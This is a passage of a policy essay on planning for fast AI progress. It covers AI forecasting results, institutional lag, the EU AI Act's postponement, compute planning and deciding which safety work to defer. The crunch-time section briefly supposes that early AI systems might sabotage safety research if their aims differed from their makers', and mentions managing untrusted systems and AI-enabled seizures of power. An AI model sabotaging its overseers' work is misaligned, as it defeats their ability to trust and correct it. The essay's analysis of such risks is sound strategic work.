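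The forecasting tool is the closest to existing. Hanania's *A New AI Forecasting Tool, BAAJA, and Spanish Elections* describes Autocast, a Metaculus tool that gives a forecast on almost any question a user types in. Hanania and Metaculus's head of product tried it on the chance of a war between the United States and China, and on whether AI will kill 80% of humanity by 2100. The tool answers both questions, but a good record on questions about the next few months is little evidence of how far to trust its forecast for 2100.

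### How AI forecasters compare with people

On short-range questions, AI has roughly caught up with the best human forecasters. The main contests give slightly different pictures:

| Contest | Human side | Result in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ForecastBench, questions from data series | Superforecasters (2024) | AI drew level in May |
| ForecastBench, questions from prediction platforms | Superforecasters (2024) | By July, one AI company's system ranked higher |
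| Metaculus Cup, summer | Hundreds of entrants | AI came first, second and fifth |
| Metaculus bot tournament, summer | Ten professional forecasters | People led by 0.26 points per question, well within chance |

ForecastBench's data questions are about, for example, where a share price or an economic statistic will be on a given date. Software generates them, and they suit a machine that can look up many past values. Questions from prediction platforms are more often about one-off events, which call for judgement. Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* therefore gives more weight to the result on platform questions. It also says the evidence fits AI being equal to people better than it fits AI being superior. In an earlier post, *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, the institute had extrapolated that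 AI would draw level overall in November 2026, a few months later than it did.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes this result. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' work, so it has an interest in the answer, but some of its objections are strong. The human forecasts come from a single round in 2024, when the superforecasters worked largely alone and rarely updated, although they do better in teams. Some of the supposedly harder questions, such as whether Messi would score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup, also depend mainly on data. And an AI can score well by copying market prices. Forecasts by one older model, GPT-4.5, had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it had been shown. Such copying is of little use to a government that can already see the market price, and it is impossible where no market exists.

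Early results can also overstate how well AI forecasts. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* reports that four Google DeepMind models ranked above the superforecasters on ForecastBench's preliminary table in March 2026, but three of them had dropped below by April as more questions resolved.

The objection about old human forecasts does not apply to Metaculus's bot tournaments, in which professionals and bots compete in the same season. The professionals led by about 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that the lead shrank to 1.25 points in spring 2026 and 0.26 in summer. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot. But by 2026 the professionals no longer led "by a large margin", as *Not So Fast* had reported. The forecaster Robert de Neufville wrote in 2025 that AI could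 not compete with the best people. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), he writes that he now thinks it is close, though he works with a company that sells AI forecasts.

Cheap forecasts of this quality would extend many people's foresight. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* cites 2015 research in which superforecasters predicted events 300 days ahead about as reliably as ordinary forecasters did 60 days ahead. An agency that went from ordinary to excellent forecasting might gain eight months of foresight. That would be very useful for a budget or an election but would not let anyone see years ahead.

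The contests say much less about the questions that planners for transformative AI care about. The Metaculus Cup looks only about four months ahead, and Metaculus's spring bot tournament asked about events that would resolve by May at the latest. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* lists several kinds of question on which AI is weaker or has hardly been tested:

- **Conditional questions** ask how likely something is if something else happens, for instance how an election result would change the risk of a stock-market crash. When the Forecasting Research Institute tested these about a year earlier, AI did significantly worse than on ordinary questions.
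- **Causal questions** ask what difference an action would make. A recession may be more likely after one party wins only because voters were already angry about the economy. The institute is using a computer strategy game to study these, because researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and see what happens.
- **Long-range questions** take too long to score.
- **Questions about AI progress** have repeatedly caught out both people and machines. In summer 2026, leading forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a famous set of unsolved problems in mathematics, that year. The essay counts this among their underestimates.

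One explanation for the last weakness is that good forecasters usually start from how often similar things have happened and adjust a little. That works badly if AI has no close precedent, and a person with one big idea, such as that larger models keep getting better, can then do better than a careful forecaster. Some experts instead see a single run of bad luck, because AI abilities tend to improve together, so one mistake spoils many forecasts. Telling an AI to assume fast progress doesn't solve the problem. According to the institute's researchers, the AI just raises all its AI-related estimates without working out what would follow.

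A minister's question about whether a particular treaty would make AI safer in 2032 combines all four kinds. AI forecasters have proven strong on questions about the next few months whose answers nobody will dispute. Even on those questions, an AI that reads only public information has no information about a laboratory's secrets beyond what its sources contain.

### Trust, access and faster rivals

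People who explore possible futures for a living use AI, but many have doubts about its work. The World Economic Forum's *AI in Strategic Foresight* (2025), written with the OECD, draws on a survey of 167 foresight experts in 55 countries. They valued AI mainly for saving time on repetitive and laborious tasks. Many worried that it makes things up, and that it relies too much on existing knowledge to imagine a future unlike the past. The survey predates the forecasting results of 2026, so some of the complaints about quality may be out of date. But winning a forecasting contest wouldn't show that AI can imagine such a future, because contestants are given the questions, and much of a foresight expert's job is to think of questions nobody has asked.

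Trust also depends on who built the tool. A regulator might ask an AI company's model how dangerous that company's next product is. Even if the answer were honest, a suspicious member of parliament could not easily check it. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that companies could gain influence by deciding which positions their models will argue for, even if everyone had equal access to those models.

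Access to forecasts looks like the smaller problem for now. Hindustan Times reports that human superforecasters can charge more than $10,000 and take a week, while one company's AI takes ten minutes and costs a few dollars. One man in Texas spent under 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars building the bot that won the Metaculus Cup. However, whoever has the best forecasts may prefer to keep them private. A developer at one forecasting firm turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on a prediction market, and he could hardly have done that if everyone else had known what he knew.

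Better tools may even leave a government more confused if its rivals have them too. In the book chapter *AI as Strategist*, RAND researcher Mazarr (2026) imagines countries whose strategy comes mostly from AI systems that respond to one another. He gave Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini strategic scenarios and let them react to each other's moves. The exercises suggested to him that AI strategists would trade dozens of moves a day, constantly probing for an advantage, and that even models aware of the risk of escalation could be drawn towards conflict. Leaders might be afraid to take back control, because they would then be competing at human speed against a machine.

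Mazarr calls this evidence anecdotal, and he doubts that leaders will ever hand over strategy completely. A chatbot can also announce a move much more easily than a state can make one. Moving a fleet takes weeks and passing sanctions takes votes, so rivals would have time to understand those moves however quickly a machine had thought of them. Cyber operations, diplomatic messages and financial trades have no such delay. Suppose a minister's AI can explain each of these moves so well that she needs only an hour to understand it and approve a reply. If the other side makes thirty moves a day, she will still fall further behind every day.

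## Why people and institutions do not speed up at the same rate

The fourth step of the argument is that people and institutions speed up less than technology does. If everything sped up equally, history would only run faster, and nobody would need a new way of planning. MacAskill and Moorhouse call this uneven speedup *asymmetric acceleration* and point out that speeding up technology has the same effect as slowing down everything that does not speed up with it.

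### A century in ten years

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* imagines the events of 1925 to 2025 all happening by 1935. Physicists discover nuclear fission in mid-1926 and test the first atomic bomb about 200 days later. The Second World War lasts seven months. Thirty newly independent states write constitutions within a year. The Cuban Missile Crisis, which took thirteen days in 1962, lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that if they had been forced to decide within 24 hours, they would have taken a quite different course, "filled with far more risks".

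In the second version of the thought experiment, technology advances as it did from 1925 to 2025, but everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day, about a tenth of a normal waking day. As in the first version, people have a tenth of the usual time to understand each invention and decide what to do about it.

The missile crisis is a less certain example than it looks, because a crisis gets shorter only if whatever sets its deadline speeds up. One deadline in Cuba was the day Soviet crews would have the missiles ready to fire, and better technology could well have brought that day forward. But the two governments spent much of the thirteen days exchanging letters and deciding what to do. If people don't speed up, those parts take as long as before, and faster technology may produce more crises instead of shorter ones. The compressed century has more than one nuclear close call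 a year, and a government with two weeks for each would be under strain but could still deliberate.

The picture of a short waking day also assumes everyone is slowed equally, whereas a real government could move officials from farm subsidies to AI. And it leaves out help from AI advisers, which MacAskill and Moorhouse think might be significant. They claim only that good decisions would still have to wait for people to think and for institutional schedules.

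People who are already busy can fall far behind even without a tenfold acceleration. Suppose a parliamentary committee can settle ten questions a year on average, and that both the arrival of questions and the time spent on each vary at random. By the standard formula for queues, the average question is settled 1/(10 − *a*) years after it arrives, where *a* is the average number arriving each year. That is about ten weeks if five arrive each year and a year if nine do. If twelve arrive each year, the backlog grows for as long as that rate continues. A little more than a doubling of its work could therefore overwhelm a committee that had coped well for decades.

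### What is slow, and why

| Process | What sets its pace | What AI could shorten |
|---|---|---|
| Elections | The law fixes the dates | Almost nothing, unless people change the law |
| Treaties | Governments have to agree and then ratify | Drafting, finding compromises, checking compliance |
| Training | People learn at human speed | Teaching, and how much anyone needs to learn |
| Construction | Materials, permits and physical work | Design, and later perhaps the work itself |
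| Trust | People want to see a record first | Little, except where results come quickly |
| Deliberation | People have to weigh things up for themselves | Research and the search for arguments |

Some of this slowness is deliberate. A fixed term lets a government finish something before voters judge it, and a long ratification gives opponents time to object. But if an intelligence explosion took a year, voters in most democracies would have no chance to replace the government handling it. Chief executives typically stay for years too, and finding a successor can take months or longer.

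Slow institutions can also preserve good decisions. According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, the last significant international agreement on outer space has stood almost unchanged for nearly 60 years. Rules that governments agree on now, good or bad, could therefore still apply during an intelligence explosion, when governments would have no time to negotiate new ones.

Deliberation is the hardest process to assess, because AI could do a great deal of thinking for people. Stefan Torges discusses how much this would help in *How long is the long reflection?*, a November 2026 essay in Forethought's newsletter, *ForeWord*. The "long reflection" is a proposed period in which humanity would work out what it values before settling its long-term future. In 2018, MacAskill suggested that ten billion people might debate for 10,000 years. By 2026, Torges had the impression that people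 in the field took seriously the idea that it might take only weeks or months with AI's help.

Torges objects that reflection involves both *learning* and what he calls *becoming*. AI could help enormously with learning, which means acquiring more accurate beliefs. People would still absorb the results at roughly their own pace, unless they deferred to the AI as patients defer to doctors.

Becoming means changing what one values. Suppose an AI simulates a vengeful man's future and tells him that a wiser version of himself would give up revenge, but he still wants it. Torges thinks that only going through the experience could change him, and that this happens on the timescale of a human life. Handing the decision to an AI would not avoid the problem, because the man would first have to choose whether it should serve his present values or the ones he might come to have.

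This shows that people have to change their values themselves, but not that doing so must take decades. Some people change theirs within months, for instance after a bereavement or a religious conversion, and Torges himself thinks AI could act as a mentor or coach. He also allows an exception if there are moral facts and grasping them is enough to motivate people, because reflection would then require only learning.

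Most decisions about AI policy depend more on learning facts than on people working out what they value. A safety agency choosing tests for a new model, for example, mainly needs facts. A parliament deciding whether AI systems should have legal rights also has to settle what its citizens care about, and faster research would help less with that question.

### Why law lags behind technology

The *pacing problem* is that technology changes faster than the law that governs it. In *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025*, published by the ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, Lan Xue of Tsinghua University calls this probably the greatest challenge for practical and effective governance. Another contributor, Chris Meserole of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, complains that the international risk-management standard for AI took four to five years to develop. Over four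 and a half years, a technology that doubles every two years improves about fivefold, while METR's task time horizon would grow more than ten-thousandfold if it doubled every four months.

A standard does not go out of date in proportion to that number. A requirement to record accidents and name a responsible manager suits weak and strong models alike, but a list of dangerous abilities to test for needs frequent additions. The pacing problem is worst for rules that describe the technology in detail, which is one reason to write rules that officials can revise.

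Acting sooner would not be enough, because early rules may be wrong. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described what people now call the *Collingridge dilemma*. While a technology is new, it is easy to change, but people know too little about its effects to say what to change. By the time the effects are clear, companies and people's habits depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. In 1905, for example, a town could easily have restricted cars, but few people foresaw suburbs where daily life would depend on driving.

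Acceleration makes the dilemma worse even if people learn about the effects faster. Suppose a technology's effects become clear after four years, changing it becomes too expensive after ten, and passing a law takes three. Legislators then have three years to spare. If the technology spreads and reveals its effects twice as fast, its effects become clear after two years and changing it becomes too expensive after five. Passing a law still takes three years, so legislators have no time to spare. At four times the original pace, the law comes eighteen months too late.

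The deadline for AI may be further off than this suggests. Narayanan and Kapoor expect businesses to adopt AI slowly, so dependence on it may take years to build up. Developers also replace their models often, which is much easier than moving a motorway. But some steps are irreversible from the first day. A company that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, cannot recall the copies.

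### The European Union's AI Act

Technology only partly overtook the EU's AI Act, which is often cited as a law that failed to keep up. The European Commission proposed the Act in April 2021. The draft classified AI systems mainly by their use and put strict duties on "high-risk" uses such as screening job applicants. ChatGPT, released in November 2022, fitted this scheme badly because people could use the same model for almost anything. Legislators added separate duties for general-purpose models before the Act entered into force in August 2024.

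Technical change clearly altered the law's content, but it is less clear that it caused much delay. The Act took about 39 months from proposal to entry into force, while the EU's general data protection regulation, which had no comparable shock, took about 52.

The later delay has other causes. Many of the high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them. The amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the deadline. According to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), stand-alone systems, such as those used in employment, education and credit assessment, now have until 2 December 2027, and AI inside regulated products such as medical devices and toys has until 2 August 2028.

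In TRT World's *EU delays rollout of high-risk AI regulations until end of 2027*, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president, says the standards and guidelines companies needed were not ready. The article also mentions reports of lobbying by technology firms and pressure from Washington. The lawyer Joerg Heidrich supports the practical explanation for the delay, saying in The Decoder's *Europe's answer to AI regulation complexity* that the August 2026 deadline was practically impossible to meet. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, points to the language of competitiveness around the amendment. She thinks the Act regulates too much, and that with these largely cosmetic changes Brussels "only bought (itself) more time".

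None of these explanations requires AI to have changed quickly, nor does the EU's choice of which duties to postpone. It postponed rules for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, which had been in the draft since 2021, but kept the timetable for the rules on general-purpose models, which legislators wrote largely in response to ChatGPT. If rapid technical change had been the main cause, the EU would more likely have postponed the general-purpose rules and kept the older ones on schedule. Rapid change may have made the missing standards harder to write, but standards take years anyway. Administrative slowness and politics therefore probably explain most of the postponement. The delay is still evidence that institutions are slow, but it is weak evidence that faster AI made them miss the deadline.

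The episode also shows that the EU can move fairly quickly. The amendment took eight months, about a fifth as long as the original Act. *EU adopts new AI rules, postpones high-risk obligations* (Pala, 2026) reports that legislators fast-tracked it because industry and member states doubted that companies and regulators would be ready. The amendment also bans AI systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent, starting in December 2026. But a postponement is easier to pass than new duties, because the companies it affects have little reason to resist.

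### Buying computing capacity ahead of demand

A company can decide faster than 27 governments, but it still has to wait for data centres. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in February 2026 that building or reserving one takes a year or two, so Anthropic has to decide well in advance how much computing capacity it will want. Its revenue had been growing tenfold a year and stood at an annual rate of about $10 billion at the start of 2026. If that growth continued, the annual rate would reach $1 trillion by the end of 2027.

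Suppose the company had ordered $1 trillion a year of computing on that basis. Revenue would reach only $250 billion if it grew fivefold a year instead, or $100 billion if the tenfold growth came a year late. Amodei said that even $800 billion in revenue would mean bankruptcy. He therefore bought less computing than the trend implied, and accepted that Anthropic might be unable to serve all its customers.

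Guessing too low is safer but still harms a company. Amodei explained that a company that does this makes good profits, but its customers use the computing capacity that its researchers need. Rivals also get time to win over customers the company can't serve well.

Within months, Anthropic's guess had proved too low. In May, Amodei said the company had planned for tenfold growth a year but had grown at an annualized rate of 80-fold in the first quarter. VentureBeat reports that the service became less reliable, particularly at peak hours. Most of the extra capacity in Anthropic's deals with other suppliers was not due until late 2026 or early 2027, so it turned to Elon Musk's SpaceX, even though Musk had written in February that Anthropic "hates Western Civilization". It arranged to use all of Colossus 1, a SpaceX data centre in Memphis with more than 220,000 chips.

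After three months, demand was about 1.7 times what Anthropic had planned for, a smaller error than comparing 80 with 10 suggests. Eighty-fold growth in a year means roughly tripling in a quarter, while tenfold growth means an increase of about 78%. One exceptional quarter may also be a poor guide to the rest of the year. But nobody can build a data centre in three months, so even a 1.7-fold gap was too large for Anthropic to close by itself.

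It could close the gap quickly because Musk's AI company had overestimated demand and built more capacity than users of its chatbot, Grok, needed. Companies can trade capacity this way as long as some overestimate demand while others underestimate it. If they all underestimated it at once, there would be little capacity left to rent.

Patel asked why Amodei did not buy far more computing power, since he expected AI equivalent to "a country of geniuses in a data center" within about one to three years. Amodei replied that he was fairly confident about the technology but much less sure how soon customers would pay trillions of dollars for it, which might take one year or two, or conceivably five. Not knowing how slowly its customers would move made Anthropic's own planning harder.

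### Emergencies and delegation

Institutions can move much faster in an emergency. After the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed in September 2008, the US Congress took less than three weeks to approve a $700 billion rescue of the financial system, although it rejected the first version. Developing a new vaccine had usually taken many years, but in 2020 British regulators authorized one for COVID-19 less than eleven months after scientists published the virus's genome.

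Only some steps in the COVID vaccine effort sped up greatly. Amodei told Patel that it took a year and a half to get the vaccine to everyone, but many people in poor countries waited longer. Manufacturing, delivery and public trust limited the pace even after the science was done. The science itself was quick partly because researchers had spent years on related viruses and on the mRNA method. The vaccine is therefore good evidence that institutions can act fast when researchers have already studied the problem, but weaker evidence that they can do so with a new one.

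People also have to agree that there is an emergency. A bank failure or a full hospital is hard to miss, but AI may advance in steps that each look too modest to persuade people that something serious is happening. And governments speed up one task partly by taking attention away from others. That can work for one crisis in a decade, but it would work much less well if AI caused a new crisis every few months.

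Institutions could also delegate more of their work to AI, as AI companies already do. VentureBeat reports that Claude writes most of Anthropic's code, and its engineers direct several AI agents at once. But people still have to check the work. In spring 2026, three bugs that Anthropic's internal tests had missed made its coding tool worse for several weeks. In October, Fortune reported that Anthropic saw human attention as the bottleneck in supervising many agents. Anthropic has unusually good access to AI and staff who know how to use it, so other organizations will probably find supervision at least as hard.

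Governments are further behind in using AI. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* noted in 2025 that American and British officials working in sensitive areas could not easily use the most powerful models available to the public. Leaders could change the rules that cause this fairly quickly, but it is harder to change how they choose their advisers. MacAskill and Moorhouse observe that politicians could already get better advice from impartial experts, but often prefer people they know, who are loyal and share their ideology. They would not necessarily listen to an AI just because it was right more often.

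Torges is more optimistic about this obstacle. He expects people to defer to much more accurate AI systems on factual questions, because the systems would keep being right and people who deferred quickly would do better. If this happened, much of the lag in learning would disappear. Once an AI had a long record of correct safety assessments, a drug regulator might accept a new one within an hour.

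Agreements are harder to delegate to AI than tasks that only need a correct answer, because the parties also have to consent. Two AI negotiators might work out the best possible arms treaty in an afternoon, but it would bind neither government until both had accepted it. If negotiation used to take three years and ratification one, the whole process would still take about a year.

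## Which work to do now and which to leave for later

The last step of the argument is that actors should plan differently. Their most basic choice is which work to do now and which to leave until the event they are planning for is closer or AI can help. If ratifying a treaty takes a year however good the AI negotiators are, governments that want one in time have to start early. But people foresee distant events poorly, so those who start early often work on the wrong thing.

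### General work first, specific work later

Toby Ord's 2014 essay for the Global Priorities Project described nearsightedness as a reason to wait. It also gave four reasons to act early.

*Course setting* means checking whether one is going in the right direction. A charity that trains specialists for the wrong risk wastes more the longer it carries on, so it should check soon. *Self-improvement* covers lasting gains in ability that need little upkeep, such as a degree or a better-run organization. People who make these gains early have more years to use them.

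*Growth* means using labour now to have more labour later, by investing money or recruiting people. Ord guessed that an hour spent building a movement early on could produce a hundred hours of work later, though he warned that rapid growth can change a movement's values or make it more likely to collapse. Finally, some work has *serial depth*, meaning its stages must be done in order, like building the floors of a skyscraper. Ord was least sure about this reason, because the business examples he knew of took a couple of years at most.

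Money, influence and general skills lose little value when we can't foresee which final steps will matter, because they can serve any of them. Ord therefore recommended concentrating on these for about a decade and doing more of the specific research after that. He thought it plausible, though only as a guess, that specific research done immediately had less than a tenth of the value it would have later, and that early growth or course setting could be worth ten times as much. He made exceptions for early research that would show whether a risk was real, win academic respect for a field, or give a young movement something concrete to offer.

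### The advice twelve years on

In 2014 Ord was planning for a wait of 25 to 35 years. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026), his median date for transformative AI is 2038, and his 80% interval runs from 3 years away to 100. A shorter wait hurts growth most, because growth compounds. The 20% in this table is an invented rate for a young movement:

| Years left to grow | Savings growing 3% a year | Movement growing 20% a year |
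|---|---|---|
| 30 | 2.4× | 237× |
| 12 | 1.4× | 8.9× |
| 3 | 1.1× | 1.7× |

No movement would grow 237-fold at a steady rate, because it would run out of people who are easy to recruit. But the case for recruiting first is much stronger with 30 years left than with 12, and little of it remains with three.

The 2014 advice also called for a decade of general work, which ended around 2024. Someone who followed it should now be using what they built up. The case for waiting has weakened too, because safety researchers can now experiment on real systems.

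Ord still recommends some slow projects. He estimates that a book takes about five years to plan, write, publish and have an effect, and that there is about a one in five chance of transformative AI arriving in that time. Even if the book would be worthless once transformative AI arrives, it keeps four fifths of its expected value. This calculation depends heavily on his forecast. If Kokotajlo's date of about 2030 is right, the same book would probably come too late.

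Ord supports his view with two successes. Giving What We Can, which he and Will MacAskill launched in 2009 to encourage people to give to charity, has more than 10,000 members. AI governance was one scholar's proposal for a new field when Ord first heard of it ten years ago, and hundreds of people now work in it. But he picked these examples in hindsight, and a fair test would also count the fields and organizations that failed.

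He rejects waiting until the arrival date is clear, because by then only crude emergency measures would be left. He would prepare somewhat more for an early arrival than its probability alone suggests, because the world would be least ready then. Some AI researchers would go further, because if transformative AI arrived early, fewer people would be working on the problem and the world would be more like today's, which makes it easier to plan for. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) treats this as an open question, and recommends weighing how likely each arrival date is against how much good the same resources would do if that date proved correct.

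### Leaving questions to later AI

Ord's 2014 essay was about spreading human labour over several decades. Some AI strategy researchers now propose a "just-in-time" approach, which also relies on AI labour. There are more open questions about how to handle advanced AI than people have time to study. At some point AI will greatly increase the capacity for such research, and answers that took people months may then take hours. Work done today would add very little to that later research, unless it informs a decision made before then or helps AI become useful sooner. So researchers should concentrate on decisions that people will face before AI provides that extra capacity.

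Supporters of this approach put the end of the early period shortly after strategic research capacity reaches 100 times its present level. They guess that this will be roughly five years from now, with a range of about one and a half to fifteen. Until then, they would study which dangers could arise before superintelligence, which checks on power will stop working once AI does much of society's work, and which early choices will be hard to reverse. They would mostly postpone designing laws for living alongside superintelligent agents and deciding how to divide up galaxies. They would do some work on basic concepts now, because AI may learn to do research within existing concepts before it can invent better ones.

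Taken literally, the rule could justify postponing a question forever, because more and better AI labour will always be available a year later. Each question therefore needs a deadline, set by the decision that depends on the answer. The rule also applies only to work that consists almost entirely of thinking, so the prospect of AI soon being good at strategy is no reason to delay building a vaccine factory.

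How much a likely flood of later work should reduce the value of work today is partly a matter of arithmetic. Suppose a piece of research would be worth *V* if nobody else did it. With probability *p*, AI later does over a hundred times as much work on the question in time, which leaves today's contribution worth at most a hundredth of *V*. Otherwise no appreciable help arrives. The expected value is then at most

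(1 − p) × V + p × V/100

If *p* is 50%, this is about half of *V*, and if *p* is 90%, about a tenth. So a question that AI has an even chance of taking over is still worth studying now if it is more than twice as valuable as the best urgent one. Research questions often differ by more than that, so the chance that AI will help later doesn't rule out a topic on its own.

The same reasoning suggests how to divide effort within a whole field. Suppose returns are logarithmic, so each doubling of the work on a topic adds the same benefit. The value of one more hour is then inversely proportional to the hours already spent. For every 100 hours on an urgent topic, the field should spend about 50 on an equally important one with a 50% chance of later help, and about 10 if the chance is 90%. This is much more work than the brief first look that the just-in-time approach recommends for most postponed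 questions.

Supporters accept the arithmetic but dispute how to apply it. Research on a postponed question matters mainly if AI help doesn't arrive, so they would design it for that situation from the start. The researcher should also ask how much she could achieve then, which might be more or less than usual. Making the help more likely to arrive might be better still.

Supporters and critics also disagree about how high *p* can be. Critics doubt that it often exceeds 90%, because outside researchers may not get access to the best systems, AI may become good at engineering long before it becomes good at philosophy, and people may need an answer early so that others have time to accept it. Supporters reply that some tasks come so long after the early period that much more capacity will almost certainly arrive first. They suggest that people before the industrial revolution could reasonably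 have predicted that humanity would become far better at thinking about space before anyone reached the moon.

They would have been right, but they would also have had about two centuries between the industrial revolution and the moon landing. In an intelligence explosion, AI that can advise on a problem might arrive a few months before AI that causes it. A *p* above 90% is therefore easier to defend for dividing up galaxies, which has to wait for spacecraft, than for a constitutional crisis, which could come sooner.

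### When deferring fails

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that some problems can wait for superintelligence, but describe four situations in which waiting fails.

Some challenges arrive before the AI that could help with them. For example, a group could use AI of intermediate ability to seize a country, and superintelligence could not then restore the balance of power, because the group would control that superintelligence. One response is to prepare early, and another is to delay the challenge. Governments could, for instance, agree to ban sending settlement probes beyond the Solar System for now, which would leave time to work out better rules with AI's help.

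Governments may also be setting precedents already. They are forming norms on autonomous weapons, and MacAskill and Moorhouse expect major new agreements on outer space by about 2027. But rushing to set a lasting precedent is only worthwhile if the precedent is good. If nobody yet knows what a good rule would be, a temporary one is safer.

Other work, such as negotiating and training, takes years. Finding a clever idea can also take a long time. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (Wiblin, 2026), Ord describes how the United States and the Soviet Union proved to each other that they were destroying bombers by sawing them in half where the other side's spy planes could see. Ord thinks people come up with such solutions only after thinking about a problem for a long time. AI could shorten that search, though both governments would still have to trust the result.

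Some agreements are possible only while nobody knows who will win the race to superintelligence. Before it exists, the United States and China might each prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's power and resources to a 20% chance of having all of it. Once one of them has won, it no longer has that reason to share.

The governments can still make this bargain if they are somewhat overconfident. Suppose each values a share of the world by its square root, so the first few percent matter most. A guaranteed 4% is then as good as a 20% chance of everything, because √0.04 = 0.2. If both governments think they have a 70% chance of winning, each will accept 49%, so they can make a deal. If both think they have an 80% chance, each wants at least 64%, and no division satisfies both. The opportunity to make a deal can therefore disappear before anyone has won.

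Enforcement is harder, because a winner with overwhelming power would have little to fear from breaking its promise. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that AI could make treaties binding, for instance if each side's automated army verifiably had to obey the agreement. That would help only if the technology arrived and both sides trusted it before one of them won.

They also argue that early work, such as gathering good data or defining questions clearly, could make AI useful for a problem some months sooner. An intelligence explosion would be short enough that a few months could determine whether the help arrives in time.

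### Crunch time

How much can wait also depends on how long the period of strong AI help lasts and how people use it. In an 80,000 Hours interview published in February 2026, Ajeya Cotra uses *crunch time* to mean the period from when AI has largely automated AI research until AI becomes too powerful to control. She thinks it might last about twelve months by default.

Cotra's plan is to spend much of the AI labour available in that period on protection instead of on making AI more capable. The AI systems would work to make their successors safe, find and fix software weaknesses before attackers exploit them, defend against engineered diseases, and help governments reach agreements. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all include some version of this in their public safety plans. Cotra would much prefer to stretch the period from one year to ten or twenty, and the plan would then also cover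 how to use the extra time.

Leaving work for early AI systems can fail in several ways. If AI went from human level to far beyond it within days or weeks, nobody would have time to respond. The first systems might be very good at AI research and poor at everything else, although Cotra hopes that researchers could then direct them to build the missing skills. The systems might also sabotage the work if their aims conflicted with those of their makers. Cotra is fairly optimistic about methods for getting useful work out of early systems that people don't fully trust.

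She thinks the most likely failure is that companies won't redirect enough of their AI labour. They had made no quantitative commitments when she spoke, and each would fear falling behind its rivals. A company with AI equal to 100,000 excellent researchers might put only 100 of them on safety. So the chance that later work makes today's redundant depends on company budgets as well as on what AI can do. Anyone who postpones a safety question until crunch time is partly betting that a few firms will give up some of their lead.

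Outsiders could try to pay for the work themselves. More than 80% of Open Philanthropy's grant money went to salaries, and Cotra thinks that within a few years most of it might be better spent on running AI systems. But the leading company might refuse to sell access to its best models, or computing power might become too expensive. A foundation could protect itself against high prices by owning chips or shares in chipmakers, but neither would give it access to a model that the developer was keeping secret.

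Cotra recommends spending the years before crunch time on the work that AI will be least able to speed up then. Her examples are physical infrastructure, stockpiles of protective equipment, and making an idea familiar, which takes time. Leaders are unlikely to use a brief opportunity for a treaty to slow AI if they have never heard anyone propose one.

### Sorting five tasks

Few tasks belong wholly to the present or the future, so it helps to divide each one:

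| Task | Part to do now | Part to leave | Main reason not to leave all of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty on space resources | Basic principles and a temporary ban on grabs | Dividing up other star systems | Precedents, and uncertainty about who will win |
| Biological defences | Factories, stockpiles, detection | Designing many of the countermeasures | Long lead times, and the threat may come before the help |
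| Drug discovery | Capacity for clinical trials | Much of the manual search for new drugs | Trials are slow |
| Training officials | General understanding of AI and its risks | Details of particular models | People learn slowly |
| Rules for AI rights | Provisional protections and rules that are easy to change | A full theory of AI welfare | Precedents |

The just-in-time case for postponing most space governance and MacAskill and Moorhouse's case for starting now are mostly about different parts of it. Asteroid mining could begin fairly early, and the first country to do it might turn a temporary technical lead into a permanent advantage. Settling other stars comes much later. If the next agreements are due by about 2027, negotiators have little time for new research and will have to use existing ideas.

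Supplies for biological defence can expire before they are needed if a government buys them too early. If a stockpile lasts five years, a government that buys one in 2026 to prepare for an attack in 2038 has to replace it in 2031 and again in 2036. A factory that makes ordinary goods may be a better investment, as long as it can switch quickly to making defensive supplies.

MacAskill and Moorhouse use drug discovery as an example of work that can wait, because AI will soon far surpass the results of manual searches. Slow trials weaken their case somewhat. Suppose a search takes two years and trials take eight. A drug found by a search that starts today would reach patients in year 10. If AI can find a better drug instantly in year 5 but trials still take eight years, that drug would arrive in year 13. Today's search would give patients three years of treatment they would otherwise have missed,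 which is a real but limited benefit. Faster trials would bring both drugs to patients sooner, along with every drug that AI finds later.

Training officials is self-improvement in Ord's sense, but a ministry loses the benefit when those officials leave. If a tenth of officials leave each year, about 73% of those trained today will still be in their jobs in three years and only 28% in twelve. A ministry that takes both dates seriously needs a course it can repeat every year more than it needs one large programme now. AI tutors may make the course better and cheaper, but a minister who first hears of an intelligence explosion after it has started will have little time to take the course.

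AI rights are the least clear case, because nobody knows which AI systems, if any, can suffer. Companies have an interest in training their products to deny that they can suffer, whatever the truth, and an industry built on the assumption that they can't would resist later changes. Granting strong rights early could also do serious harm. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that one vote per AI instance would give most political power to whichever systems copied themselves fastest. Legislators could reasonably adopt protections now that are easy to comply with, such as a ban on deliberately tormenting an AI system, and give them an expiry date. Voting rights can wait, because they would be very hard to take back.

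## Plans that are built to be revised

Deciding which tasks to do now and which to leave for later requires guessing how AI will develop, and some of the guesses will be wrong. Planners with poor foresight can still choose plans that are easy to correct. They can give something up to keep choices open, prefer measures that work tolerably in many futures, or decide in advance which events will make them reconsider. They can also promise to act in a certain way, but promises fit less easily into a revisable plan because they are useful to other people only if they are hard to revise.

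### Keeping options open

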